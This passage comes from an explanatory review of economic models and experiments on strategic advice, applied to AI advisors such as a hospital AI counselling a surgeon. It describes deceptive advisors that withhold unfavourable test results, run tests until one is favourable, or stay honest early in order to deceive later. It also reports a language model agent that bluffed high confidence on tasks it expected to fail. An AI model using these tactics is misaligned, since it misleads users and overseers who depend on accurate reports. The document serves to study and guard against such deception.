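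A second experiment with 130 students supports this explanation. Before some rounds, advisors had to predict the most common user strategy. Over all twenty rounds, 58% of advice was optimal, compared with 37% in the first experiment. Advisors who predicted correctly were 45 percentage points more likely to give optimal advice, although people who understand the game better would probably do well at both tasks. Some advisors may also have preferred honesty, since about a fifth did not shade their advice even when they could respond directly to a wary user.

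Real users may therefore face a mix of literal and strategic aligned advisors. In this game, the mix doesn't change what users should do, because even if every aligned advisor told the truth, only one in eleven recommendations of action 3 would come from an aligned advisor.

### Recommending against a suspected bias

Advisors can also distort their advice for their own benefit, even when they have no favourite among the options. Chung and Harbaugh (2019), in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, studied an expert who recommends one of two products, A or B, to a customer who may buy neither. One product is good and the other is worthless. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the expert knows which it is. The expert earns a commission only if the customer buys. An "unbiased" expert earns the same commission on either product but, unlike Ballyk's aligned advisor,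 still prefers any sale to none.

If the customer knows that the commissions are equal, honest advice is stable. A recommendation raises the expected value of one product and lowers that of the other, and the expert gains nothing by naming the wrong one. Honest advice also helps the expert by making the customer more likely to buy. In the experiment, the good product was worth 1 to the customer, whose alternative to buying was equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. In theory, a customer without advice buys half the time, and one with honest advice always buys.

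Suppose half of the experts earn $10 for selling A and $5 for selling B, the other half earn $8 for either, and customers can't tell them apart. If the biased experts always recommended A and the unbiased ones were honest, a recommended A would be good only two times in three, while a recommended B would always be good. Unbiased experts would then sell more often by recommending B, even when A was the good one. If they recommended B in half of the cases where A was good, a recommended B would be good two times in three, but a recommended A only three times in five, so B would still sell better. If no one minds lying, the shift toward recommending B continues until the recommendations carry no information.

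Chung and Harbaugh ran four versions of this game with 80 business students. The table covers the last five rounds of each version. The rate of false recommendations of A is the percentage of cases where B was the good product but the advisor recommended A, out of all cases where B was the good product.

| | False recommendations of A | False recommendations of B | Customers accept A | Customers accept B |
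|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal commissions | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Higher commission on A, known to customers | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Commissions unknown, biased experts | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Commissions unknown, unbiased experts | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| Equal commissions, customers value A more | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

When customers suspected a bias towards A, unbiased experts falsely recommended B 51% of the time, compared with 10% when customers knew the commissions were equal. The experts learned to do this during the experiment. Customers grew suspicious of recommendations for A, but they may not have realised that recommendations for B had become unreliable too. They accepted recommendations for B 72% of the time, when the best rate given the experts' behaviour was about 66%.

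The experiment had only four sessions. Everyone played the versions in the same order, so practice could explain some of the increase in lying. But the main shifts in the experts' behaviour appeared in all four sessions. They also don't fit a simple drift towards dishonesty, because biased and unbiased experts lied in opposite directions.

### Pandering

In the last row of the table, the experts had no bias between the products and customers knew it, but a good B was worth only half as much to customers as a good A. Honestly recommending B would therefore lose about half of the sales. When B was the good product, experts falsely recommended A 62% of the time, leaving customers who followed the advice with nothing of value.

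In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an agent who agrees with the decision maker about which project is best but ignores the value to her of choosing none. They show that this leads to what economists call pandering, where the agent leans towards "conditionally better-looking" projects even when both he and the decision maker would be better off with another one.

A project can look better in this sense even though it is worse on average. Suppose a standard treatment is always worth 0.6, while a new one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.1, for an average of 0.55. An honest advisor would recommend the new treatment only if it was worth 1, so a surgeon with an alternative worth 0.7 would accept that recommendation. She would reject an honest recommendation of the standard treatment. An advisor that wanted her to accept something would be tempted to recommend the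 new treatment even when it was worth 0.1.

An AI advisor has a similar incentive if its developers reward it for recommendations that users accept. If the surgeon already suspects appendicitis, recommending an appendectomy is the easiest way to earn her agreement. Showing her some data can create this incentive. In slides on the same model, Che and colleagues ask how observable or verifiable differences between options affect advice about what the decision-maker can't observe. In one example, a dean can read a job candidate's CV but relies on the department to judge the research. When the visible facts favour one candidate, the department has a reason to recommend that candidate.

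### Why literal truth doesn't identify the advisor

In Ballyk's wary equilibrium, checking recommendations against the truth can mislead the user about the advisor. Among patients who need surgery, the indiscriminate advisor always recommends the right treatment and the aligned one never does, so an audit of only these patients would rank the indiscriminate advisor higher. An audit of all patients would do better, because the aligned advisor's recommendation is literally correct in 80% of cases and the indiscriminate advisor's in 20%, but a surgeon with only one recommendation has no such record to check.

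The aligned advisor's false recommendation is a lie by Sobel's definitions, but it also leaves the surgeon's beliefs closer to the truth than an honest one would. When she hears "antibiotics" in the wary equilibrium, she knows that the advisor is aligned and that the patient needs either antibiotics or surgery, so her belief that surgery is right rises from 0.20 to 4/11, or about 0.36. If the advisor had truthfully said "operate", she would have taken it for an indiscriminate advisor and her belief would have stayed at 0.20.

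When a truthful recommendation would fail, an aligned advisor could still persuade the surgeon with data. If it has results that prove the patient needs surgery, and she can trust them, she will operate once she sees them. With the experiment's payoffs, both would earn $16 instead of $13. This benefit is one possible reason to give the truthful type a high payoff from trusted data, as Swaminathan and Danks do.

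An indiscriminate advisor would show the same results for this patient, so the results wouldn't reveal which type of advisor had sent them. But the surgeon would no longer need to know the type, as long as she could be sure the advisor hadn't left out results that counted against surgery.

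## What changes when the data can be checked, selected or withheld?

If a surgeon can check an advisor's data and knows that the advisor has it, even a biased advisor ends up showing her everything. But if data is sometimes missing for innocent reasons, a deceptive advisor can hide unwelcome results by claiming to have no data. It can also show only the results that suit it, or show them all with a slanted interpretation.

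### Unravelling

Suppose the AI that recommended antibiotic doses can instead show the surgeon a test result that gives ω, the exact dose the patient needs. It can withhold the result but not forge it. Suppose first that it wants the dose to be as high as possible, whatever the patient needs.

If the AI withheld every result, the surgeon would give everyone a dose of 0.5. The AI would then do better to show any result above 0.5. The surgeon would infer that a missing result is below 0.5 and give those patients 0.25. Now the AI gains by showing results between 0.25 and 0.5, so the dose for patients without a result falls to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the AI has nothing left worth hiding.

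*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A seller who truthfully says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller discloses, and even a monopolist can't mislead them. If disclosure and checking cost nothing, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

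Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result without reasoning round by round. A salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he does must lead the buyer to an estimate at least as high as the full data would. If she understands his strategy, her estimates are also right on average, so they can't be too high either.

The AI in the previous section, which preferred a dose 0.12 higher than the patient needed, cannot gain by hiding low results. Suppose it withholds the results of a group of patients, and the surgeon gives them all a dose equal to their average need, a. If one of them needs more than a, the AI prefers an even higher dose for that patient, so it would do better to show the result. No patient in the group can therefore need more than the average, which is possible only if they all need the same dose. The surgeon can then infer any result the AI withholds.

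The surgeon's mean squared error therefore falls from 0.035 with the two-word recommendations to zero, and the AI's average loss falls from about 0.050 to 0.0144.

The surgeon can't check a recommendation to operate in the same way, but she can observe the outcome. Grossman shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when buyers can't verify a product's quality but can see whether it breaks down. A seller who offered less than a full warranty would reveal that the product was low quality. A developer could similarly agree to pay if its AI's advice turned out badly, although the outcome of an operation also depends on the surgeon.

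### When the surgeon only has to say yes or no

Unravelling relies on the user responding to each small improvement in the news. A surgeon can do this when choosing a dose, which she can adjust continuously, but not when deciding whether to operate. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that when the choice is yes or no, a sender with good news may have no reason to distinguish itself from one with worse news.

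Suppose severity is uniform between 0 and 1, and the surgeon gains by operating when it is above 0.6. The AI gains whenever she operates, and it can prove any true statement about severity. For every patient above 0.2, it proves only that severity is at least 0.2. These patients' average severity is 0.6, so she is willing to operate on all of them. For a patient at 0.9, the AI would gain nothing by proving anything more precise.

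Half of these operations are on patients with severity below 0.6. If her payoff from operating is severity minus 0.6, her gains and losses cancel out, and she does no better than if she never operated. Full disclosure would give her an average payoff of 0.08 per patient. This is also an equilibrium if she refuses to operate unless the AI proves that severity is above 0.6. But the AI prefers the vague equilibrium, which gives it as many operations as it could get by committing to a disclosure policy in advance.

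The user must also know which way the advisor wants to push her. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives an example in which an incumbent politician knows which of two challengers would suit a voter better, and can prove it or say nothing. The voter gets 1 from the right challenger, 0 from the wrong one and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. An equilibrium exists in which she always learns the truth, but only because she would respond to silence by believing that one particular challenger is at least 90% likely to be the right one. This is implausible, since the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is better.

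The intuitive criterion and D1 don't exclude this equilibrium, because silence is no more likely to come from one type than from the other. Gieczewski and Titova propose a rule that lets groups of types announce a joint deviation, which excludes every equilibrium except the one with silence. An AI whose payoff is highest when a surgeon orders another scan instead of choosing between two treatments would be in much the same position as the politician.

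### When the advisor may have no data

Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested studying sellers whose amount of data can't be verified, but did not do so. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts that would change their firm's share price but not its earnings. Dye's explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who has no information from one who is hiding it.

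Return to the AI that wants the highest possible dose, but suppose the test result is available only half the time. The AI can prove a result when it has one but can't prove that it has none. Let τ be the dose the surgeon gives when she sees no result. The AI hides every result below τ, so she must average the patients with no result, who need 0.5 on average, and those with hidden results, who need τ/2:

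τ = (½ × ½ + ½ × τ × τ/2) / (½ + ½ × τ), which simplifies to τ² + 2τ = 1, so τ = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414

The AI therefore hides results below 0.414. When the surgeon sees no result, the AI is hiding one about 29% of the time. On average, patients with hidden results get twice what they need, while those whose data is truly missing get too little. The surgeon's mean squared error is 0.057, compared with 0.042 if the AI showed every result it had and 0.083 if she had no data at all.

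If data is missing with probability q, the same calculation gives a threshold of √q / (1 + √q), which falls slowly as missing data becomes rarer. The AI hides results below 0.24 if data is missing one time in ten, and below 0.09 if it is missing one time in a hundred.

Now suppose only 40% of advisors are deceptive, as in the published game, and truthful advisors always show what they have. With data again available half the time, the condition becomes

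τ = (½ × ½ + ½ × 0.4 × τ × τ/2) / (½ + ½ × 0.4 × τ), which simplifies to τ² + 5τ = 2.5, so τ ≈ 0.458

Deceptive advisors can now hide more results, because the surgeon is less suspicious when she sees none. Both kinds of advisor have patients who need an average dose of 0.5, but deceptive advisors obtain 0.53 on average and truthful advisors obtain 0.48. Part of the harm from the deception therefore falls on truthful advisors' patients, who receive less than they need on average.

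An advisor can also hide bad results when tests are sometimes inconclusive. In an example in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who learns that a product is good says so, but stays silent after learning that it is bad, as if the test had been inconclusive.

Disclosure may also be costly. If the AI always has data and showing a result costs it the equivalent of 0.1 on the dose scale, it hides every result below 0.2. A result of 0.2 minus the cost equals 0.1, which is also the average of the hidden results. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this case and Dye's as versions of one model, in which the sender has a private cost of disclosure and missing data corresponds to an infinite cost.

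Costs don't always prevent unravelling in this model. If disasters are common enough, even a sender with bad news may disclose it despite the cost, to show that it is not worse. Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, which include many negative surprises that simpler models predict managers would withhold. The pattern is consistent with costs that vary between firms, and the model also allows for firms that are penalised for staying silent.

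### Choosing which results to show

"Raw" data may also have been selected. Suppose the AI has twelve test results, each scored between 0 and 1, and the right dose is their average. The surgeon has time to look at only three. Milgrom shows that such games have an equilibrium in which the seller (here, the AI) presents the most favourable items and the buyer (the surgeon) assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

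If the AI shows 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a naive surgeon averages them and gives a dose of 0.8. A sceptical surgeon reasons that the nine results the AI withheld are below 0.7. If all scores are equally likely and independent, those nine average 0.35, so the best dose is (2.4 + 9 × 0.35) / 12, or about 0.46. But she can make this correction only if she knows there are nine other results.

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018) tested how people handle selection when they know exactly what is missing. A sender saw two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and made a claim about both. The receiver saw only one card before accepting or rejecting the hand. The sender always wanted the receiver to accept, while the receiver wanted to accept only hands worth at least 11.

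A 6 means a good hand five times in nine if the sender shows a card chosen at random, but only three times in eleven if the sender always shows the higher card. In the second case, the receiver should accept only a 7 or higher, which leads to the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible hands.

Senders who could choose which card to show almost always showed the higher one. Receivers didn't respond to this as well as they could have, and earned significantly less than the theory predicted. Their earnings did not differ significantly from those of receivers who chose which card to check. This suggests that a surgeon with time for only one call to the laboratory may not gain much by choosing the result herself, at least if she knows how many results there are.

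### Tests run until one is favourable

An AI that can order tests can also create the data it selects from. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have appendicitis or not, and a test is positive for 80% of patients who have it and 30% of those who don't. After one positive test, the probability of appendicitis is 0.8 / 1.1, or 0.73. Now suppose the AI repeats the test up to five times, stops at the first positive result and shows only that result. If the errors are independent, it gets a positive result for nearly every patient with appendicitis and for 83% of the others, so the correct probability of appendicitis after seeing that result is only 0.55.

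If the surgeon thinks the AI is equally likely to have run any number of tests from one to five, her estimate after a positive result is 0.61. If she operates only when her estimate is above two thirds, a truthful AI that ran a single test can't persuade her to operate, even though she would if she knew it had run only one.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, show that being able to run extra experiments in private can hurt a sender when the receiver doesn't know how many it could run. The sender publicly commits to one experiment, then may run more in private and disclose only some of the outcomes. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can run that many and disclose them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. This works even if the extra experiments are uninformative. If the receiver is sufficiently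 uncertain about the number, and the sender could gain by adding selected results to its public experiment, the sender does worse than if it could promise not to run any more.

Dai and colleagues' main example is drug trials, which companies must report but sometimes don't. Of 4,209 trials with results due to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019, only about 41% met the one-year deadline. Dai and colleagues also cite legal filings which revealed that the drug company GSK had concealed evidence of suicidal thoughts among teenagers taking its antidepressant Paxil.

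*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) studies a partial remedy in which a sender that discloses one outcome must also disclose the outcomes of all earlier experiments. Under this rule, a hospital AI would have to show every test result up to the last one it cites. It could no longer omit four negative results that came before a positive one, but it could still omit a negative result that came afterwards.

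An advisor may also receive data that someone else has already selected. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) models a series of senders in which the evidence available to each depends on how the others behave. So a surgeon's AI could truthfully pass on everything it received from an admissions system and still give her a biased sample.

### Interpreting data that both sides can see

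Even if the surgeon sees every result, the AI can influence how she interprets them. This is particularly relevant to the published game, where the recommendation comes with the data and so adds only an interpretation.

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who can't change or hide data but can propose a model that explains it. In one example, an investor knows that an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. She initially considers every success rate equally likely. If the rate never changed, she should give the next company a 4/7 (57%) chance of success. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter. This raises the investor's estimate to 4/5 (80%).

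The investor adopts whichever explanation makes the data more likely. With a constant success rate, the probability of this exact sequence is 1/60, or 1.7%. With a change after the second company, it is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%. She therefore accepts the entrepreneur's explanation even if the rate was actually constant. An AI could similarly tell a surgeon to ignore two early blood tests because the patient's condition has since changed.

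An explanation that makes the data unsurprising also gives the user little reason to change her mind, so an advisor trying to persuade her faces a trade-off. Extra data doesn't necessarily protect her, because a long, noisy series of results fits the true explanation poorly and gives the advisor more places to claim that something changed. Competition between advisors may not help either. Each tries to fit the data better than the others, and the explanations that fit best change her beliefs least, so she may learn too little from the data.

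These results assume that people neither think of alternative explanations themselves nor take into account that the persuader can choose an explanation after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that the main results still hold when people are more sceptical of biased persuaders. But a surgeon is trained to interpret blood tests, so she is probably harder to mislead this way than an investor who relies on the entrepreneur's account.

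Requiring the AI to explain, before a test result arrives, how to interpret it would remove only some of this freedom. Aina's *Tailored Stories* models a sender who proposes several interpretations before seeing the data, and a receiver who later adopts the one that best fits what she observes.

A sender can also select data to support a particular interpretation. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a sender tries to convince a receiver that one thing causes another while disclosing as few variables as possible. A sophisticated receiver accepts the claim only if the data rules out every other explanation, including reverse causation. An AI could show a less careful user that patients given a certain drug recovered faster, and leave out that they were less ill to begin with.

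### Imperfect checks

The models so far assume that the advisor cannot forge data. In practice, a check may miss some false reports and flag some true ones. Pawlick and colleagues add a deception detector to a signalling game. It raises an alarm with probability β after a false message and α after a true one. Their sender wants the receiver to choose wrongly whatever the truth is, so in equilibrium the message never fully reveals the sender's type.

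In this model, detectors that catch a high share of false messages lead to more honest messages than detectors that avoid false alarms. Suppose one detector flags 90% of false messages and 30% of true ones, while another flags 70% of false messages and 10% of true ones. If both kinds of mistake harm the receiver equally and neither state is more than 75% likely, the model's formulas imply that the sender tells the truth 75% of the time with the first detector and 25% with the second.

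The sender tells the truth more often with the first detector because false alarms can lead the receiver to reject a true message, which is what the sender wants. This extra honesty does not improve the receiver's choices. She is right 75% of the time with either detector, because she can adjust equally well to a sender that usually lies and one that usually tells the truth. She would do better with a detector that makes both errors equally often. If it flagged 80% of false messages and 20% of true ones, she would be right 80% of the time.

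A more accurate detector can also benefit the deceiver. In the paper's application, an attacker chooses which machines on a defender's network to attack, knowing that some may be disguised decoys. When one machine in ten is a decoy and the detector is poor, the attacker ignores its alarms and attacks everything. With a better detector, the attacker responds to the alarms and leaves some real machines alone. The defender's benefit is shown in one numerical example and depends on the defender losing much more from an attack on a real machine than from an attacker avoiding a decoy.

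The hospital case differs because its truthful advisors have no incentive to mislead anyone. Suppose the hospital automatically discards data that a detector flags, and the detector catches a share β of deceptive data. In the published game, the deceptive type's payoff from sending trusted data then falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8β. The deceptive type gets 0.7 from a recommendation the surgeon ignores, so it does better sending a recommendation once β exceeds 37.5%, and the types can separate. The truthful type still does better sending data unless the detector flags more than 87% of truthful data.

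With a detector, the surgeon's expected payoff would be 1.44 − 1.2α, where α is the share of truthful reports it flags, compared with 1.32 without one. She gains only if α is below 10%, so in this game avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every deception.

The surgeon must also be bound by the rule. Otherwise, if only truthful advisors sent data, she would assume every alarm was false and rely on the data anyway. Deceptive advisors would then have no reason not to send data.

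### When data reveals the type

If the surgeon knows the data is complete and genuine, both types of advisor show it. She learns nothing about which type she has, but this no longer matters to her decision. If data may be missing, what she sees can reveal the advisor's type. The table gives the probability she assigns to the advisor being truthful, in the example where 40% of advisors are deceptive.

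| | Data missing half the time | Data missing one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive advisors hide results below | 0.458 | 0.318 |
| Belief after a result below that level | 1 | 1 |
| Belief after a result above that level | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Belief after no result | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Only truthful advisors show low results, so the surgeon can infer from a low result that the advisor is truthful, while a high result leaves her prior belief about the advisor unchanged. The inference from a low result would be less certain if deceptive advisors faced a penalty for withholding data, or if they showed low results now so that the surgeon would trust them later.

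When data is frequently missing, its absence is only weak evidence of deception, because truthful advisors often have none to show. If data is missing only one time in ten, an advisor that shows none is probably deceptive. In this example, a hospital could help expose deceptive advisors by giving surgeons an independent record of which tests the laboratory ran. Checking the results more carefully would not help, because nobody can forge them.

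## Does the wish to be trusted later keep an advisor honest?

The wish to be trusted later keeps an advisor honest only some of the time. A deceptive advisor may give good advice until a more valuable chance to deceive comes along, and a well-meaning one may lie to avoid looking biased. If bad luck could explain an advisor's failures, the wish to be trusted may not keep it honest even temporarily.

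### Building trust in order to spend it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies repeated dealings with someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Such a person benefits from building a reputation by providing accurate and valuable information, and sometimes from exploiting that reputation. In the model, a truthful advisor always tells the truth, while a deceptive one wants the opposite of what the user wants.

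Suppose an AI advises a surgeon on two patients, the second of whom is more seriously ill. A truthful advisor always gives good advice. A deceptive advisor gains only when the surgeon follows bad advice, which earns it 1 point on the first patient and 4 on the second. On the first patient, the surgeon has the same payoffs as in the hospital game (2 for following good advice, −3 for following bad advice and 0 for a review). On the second, her gains and losses are four times as large. She learns whether the first piece of advice was good before she hears the second.

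A deceptive advisor has no reputation to protect after the second patient, so it gives bad advice about that patient. The surgeon therefore follows the second piece of advice only if she thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the advisor is truthful.

If her prior is 0.7, a deceptive advisor gives good advice on the first patient. Bad advice would earn it 1 point and expose it, while good advice leaves her belief at 0.7 and lets it earn 4 points by deceiving her about the second patient. If the more serious case came first, it would deceive her immediately.

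At a prior of 0.4, she would order a review if there were only one patient. With two patients, the deceptive advisor gives good advice on the first patient four times in nine, as in the hospital game's partially separating equilibrium. Good advice again raises her belief that the advisor is honest to 0.6. She then follows the second piece of advice one time in four, so the deceptive advisor expects 1 point whether it deceives her now or waits. The first piece of advice is good two times in three, and following it earns her a third of a point on average, so the advisor's concern for its reputation makes that advice worth following.

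But early honesty also hides who is deceptive. At the prior of 0.7, the surgeon gets 2 points on the first patient and 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 2 on the second, for a total of 4. If deceptive advisors had given bad advice at once, she would have averaged 0.5 on the first patient. She would then have known whom to trust on the second and averaged 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, for a total of 6.1.

In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) find a similar trade-off when the user is uncertain about both an advisor's ability and its integrity. If all advisors tell the truth, the user can learn how able an advisor is but not whether it is biased. When she has little uncertainty about ability and cares enough about later decisions, she can do better if biased advisors sometimes lie.

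### Lying to avoid looking biased

In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the well-meaning advisor also chooses what to say. The paper's main example is a social scientist who is not racist and cares only about good policy. She concludes that affirmative action is a poor policy, but recommends it because opposing it would make her look racist, and she wants policymakers to listen to her next time.

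In a hospital version, a surgeon chooses an antibiotic dose for a patient who is equally likely to be infected or not. The right dose is 1 if the patient is infected and 0 if not. The AI reads the tests correctly three times in four. An aligned advisor shares the surgeon's objective, while a biased one always favours the highest possible dose. The surgeon's loss is the squared error in the dose, so she sets the dose equal to the probability she assigns to infection. She later finds out whether the patient was infected, and then the same AI advises her on a second patient.

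Suppose half of all advisors are aligned and tell the truth, and biased advisors care equally about both patients. Biased advisors then always say "high", and the surgeon updates her belief about the advisor as follows.

| Advice on the first patient | Outcome | Belief that the advisor is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | Either | 1 |
| "High" | Infected | 0.43 |
| "High" | Not infected | 0.20 |

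Her belief started at 0.5, so saying "high" costs the advisor trust even when it is right.

Suppose an aligned AI's reading indicates an infection. If it says "high", the surgeon gives a dose of 0.58. If it says "low", she gives 0.25, which increases the expected squared error on this patient by 0.222. But the lie also convinces her that the AI is aligned, so she makes better use of its advice on the second patient, which reduces the expected squared error there by 0.019. The lie is worthwhile if the second decision matters more than about twelve times as much as the first, for example because it sets the dose for twenty patients.

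Once aligned advisors start avoiding "high", the word becomes stronger evidence of bias, so biased advisors have more reason to avoid it too. The surgeon then learns less from "low" and reacts to it less, so a false "low" distorts her decision less. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the first piece of advice conveys no information. The loss is limited because this happens only when the first decision is relatively unimportant.

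In Ballyk's one-off game, an aligned advisor distorted its advice because the surgeon would have rejected the truth. Here the surgeon would have acted on the truth, but the advisor lies so that she will believe its later advice.

The result depends on the surgeon knowing which recommendation a biased advisor favours. The deceptive advisor in Sobel's model wants her to choose wrongly, whichever option is right, so neither recommendation looks suspicious and an aligned advisor loses nothing by telling the truth. Concern for reputation can also keep an advisor honest if the advisor is never mistaken, because any wrong recommendation would then prove bias.

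Morris identifies three effects of letting the user learn about the advisor over time, any of which can outweigh the others. Biased advisors may behave better, and the user may find out which type of advisor she has, but aligned advisors may stop being candid.

### Looking competent or looking impartial

In Morris's model, each decision concerns a new situation. But when an AI follows the same patient for a week, the correct diagnosis stays the same while evidence accumulates, and changing the advice can affect trust. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) study this in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, using a game about a pot that is either blue or red and holds five balls, three of which match its colour. In each round, the advisor draws three balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and tells a guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser then guesses the pot's colour. The advisor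 may be unbiased or may earn money whenever the guesser picks a particular colour.

An advisor that repeats the same colour every round may be biased. One that changes its advice is probably unbiased, since a biased advisor has no reason to change, but the change implies that its evidence is close to evenly split. In theory, a guesser with no other evidence should follow the advice either way, because it is still more likely to be right than wrong. If she can draw balls herself, she may have good reason to reject advice that has just changed or that never changes.

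Kamijo and colleagues tested this with 262 university students. When human advisors might be biased and guessers had no evidence of their own, guessers followed only about 75% of the advice. They were less likely to follow it when the advisor had just changed it, or the longer the advisor had repeated it. When guessers knew the advisor was unbiased, only changes reduced their likelihood of following the advice. Guessers who had seen more changes were also more likely to believe afterwards that their advisor was unbiased. Changing advice can therefore make an advisor look more impartial while reducing the advisor's influence in that round.

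Other participants received advice from a computer program. The results only partly support Kamijo and colleagues' conclusion that algorithmic advice can ease the dilemma. Guessers followed programs about 6 percentage points more often than they followed people, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The clearest increase, about 15 points, was for biased advisors, whose advice deserved less trust. Guessers resisted changes of advice from possibly biased programs almost as strongly as from people. They also knew the programs' exact rules, which a surgeon using a commercial AI system would not.

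Unbiased human advisors changed their advice more often than unbiased programs did. In about 90% of cases, they named the colour they had drawn most often in the latest round, so they probably weren't changing their advice to look impartial.

### Being paid for confidence

In the two-patient example, a single piece of bad advice proved that the advisor was deceptive, but real advisors can also give bad advice by mistake. Arghal and colleagues show how much this matters in the Confidence Game, where the user doesn't know how honest or capable an AI agent is.

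Suppose a finished coding task is worth 20 points to a programmer. Doing it herself costs 8 points and always works. An agent charges 1 point but may fail, so she should delegate only if its chance of success is above 65%. It succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and only the agent knows which kind it faces. Honest agents report high confidence only in easy tasks, while strategic agents try to maximize their total fees over two tasks. More able agents find more tasks easy.

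If the programmer doesn't delegate a task, she never sees whether the agent would have succeeded, so an agent that expects to fail can avoid the test by persuading her not to delegate. Reporting low confidence can also make the agent seem more honest but less capable, since it suggests that the agent finds many tasks hard.

Honest reporting by strategic agents cannot be an equilibrium in this game, except possibly where reports do not affect their earnings. If the programmer believed every agent was honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent reported high confidence and then failed. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

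On the last task, a strategic agent always reports high confidence if doing so makes the user delegate. If half of the agents are honest and 60% of tasks are easy, a high report then means a 72.5% chance of success, compared with 90% if all agents were honest. The user still delegates at 72.5%.

On the first task, the agent must also consider the second fee. Arghal and colleagues consider a programmer who delegates only after a high report and would do so even if every strategic agent bluffed. They distinguish three cases by what would happen to an agent's reputation if every strategic agent did bluff.

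| The agent's reputation after she delegates | What a strategic agent does with a hard first task |
|---|---|
| Survives even a failure | Always bluffs |
| Survives a success but not a failure | Always bluffs if it is impatient enough, otherwise sometimes |
| Does not survive either outcome | Always bluffs if the first fee matters more than the second, otherwise sometimes |

In the middle case, a bluff earns the first fee but has an 80% chance of failing and losing the second. The agent therefore always bluffs if the first fee is worth more to it than 80% of the second. A more patient agent bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the programmer undecided about trusting it again.

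With the numbers above, and ignoring differences in ability, a patient strategic agent bluffs on 44% of hard tasks if the person it advises thinks 40% of agents are honest. It bluffs on 75% if she thinks half are honest, and on all of them if she thinks 60% are. The more she trusts agents, the more readily she blames a failure on bad luck, so a good reputation encourages bluffing. Making the agent even more patient doesn't reduce the bluffing, but only makes her forgive failures more often.

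Agents can also under-report their confidence, but only in an unusual equilibrium where the programmer takes low confidence to be at least as good a sign as high confidence. Strategic agents then report low confidence on all easy tasks and high confidence on some hard ones. Honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks and low confidence on hard ones, so this reversal is possible only if the programmer thinks honest agents are a minority.

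These results cover two tasks and a programmer who never delegates just to learn about the agent. If she did, agents would find it harder to avoid being tested.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it the true probability that it would succeed at each task, so any false report came from its response to the game and not from poor self-knowledge. They varied how much the user trusted the agent and how much the agent valued the first fee across 100 settings.

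The model claimed high confidence in 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances of success, claiming high confidence in 98% of the tasks it would probably complete.

The advisor still bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in cases where a strategic agent should always bluff. Its choices nearly always matched its stated payoff estimates, but those estimates were too pessimistic. In settings where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. A model that predicted users' responses more accurately might therefore bluff more.

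Incentives may not explain all of the bluffing, because in 36 of the 100 settings no report could have changed the agent's earnings.

The problem persisted when the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, it was already overconfident, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. The game doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy. It also cut the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers from 29 percentage points to 14. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time when the model was asked directly and 74% of the time in the game.

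Arghal and colleagues used the model's reporting in the first experiment to calculate how much users would lose. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she would gain by using a perfectly honest agent instead of doing every task herself. Of this loss, 71% is due to information that the reports no longer contain, so no user could recover it. A user could recover the rest if she knew how the agent reported and how common honest and able agents were.

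The unrecoverable share of the loss rises with the user's trust, from 59% when she thinks one agent in ten is honest to 95% when she thinks nine in ten are. If every agent is strategic and fewer than 64% are able, a user who believes the reports would be better off without an agent. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the possible gain.

These calculations use a simulated user and one model's behaviour, so the 68% does not estimate what people lose in practice. The split is more informative because it shows that teaching users to be sceptical would address less than a third of the loss.

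### Is it safer to recommend or to send data?

A hospital that scores advice against outcomes cannot score an advisor that sends only data, so sending data may seem safer to an advisor that wants to be trusted later. The advisors in these models do not choose between data and recommendations, so the effect of reputation on that choice is an inference.

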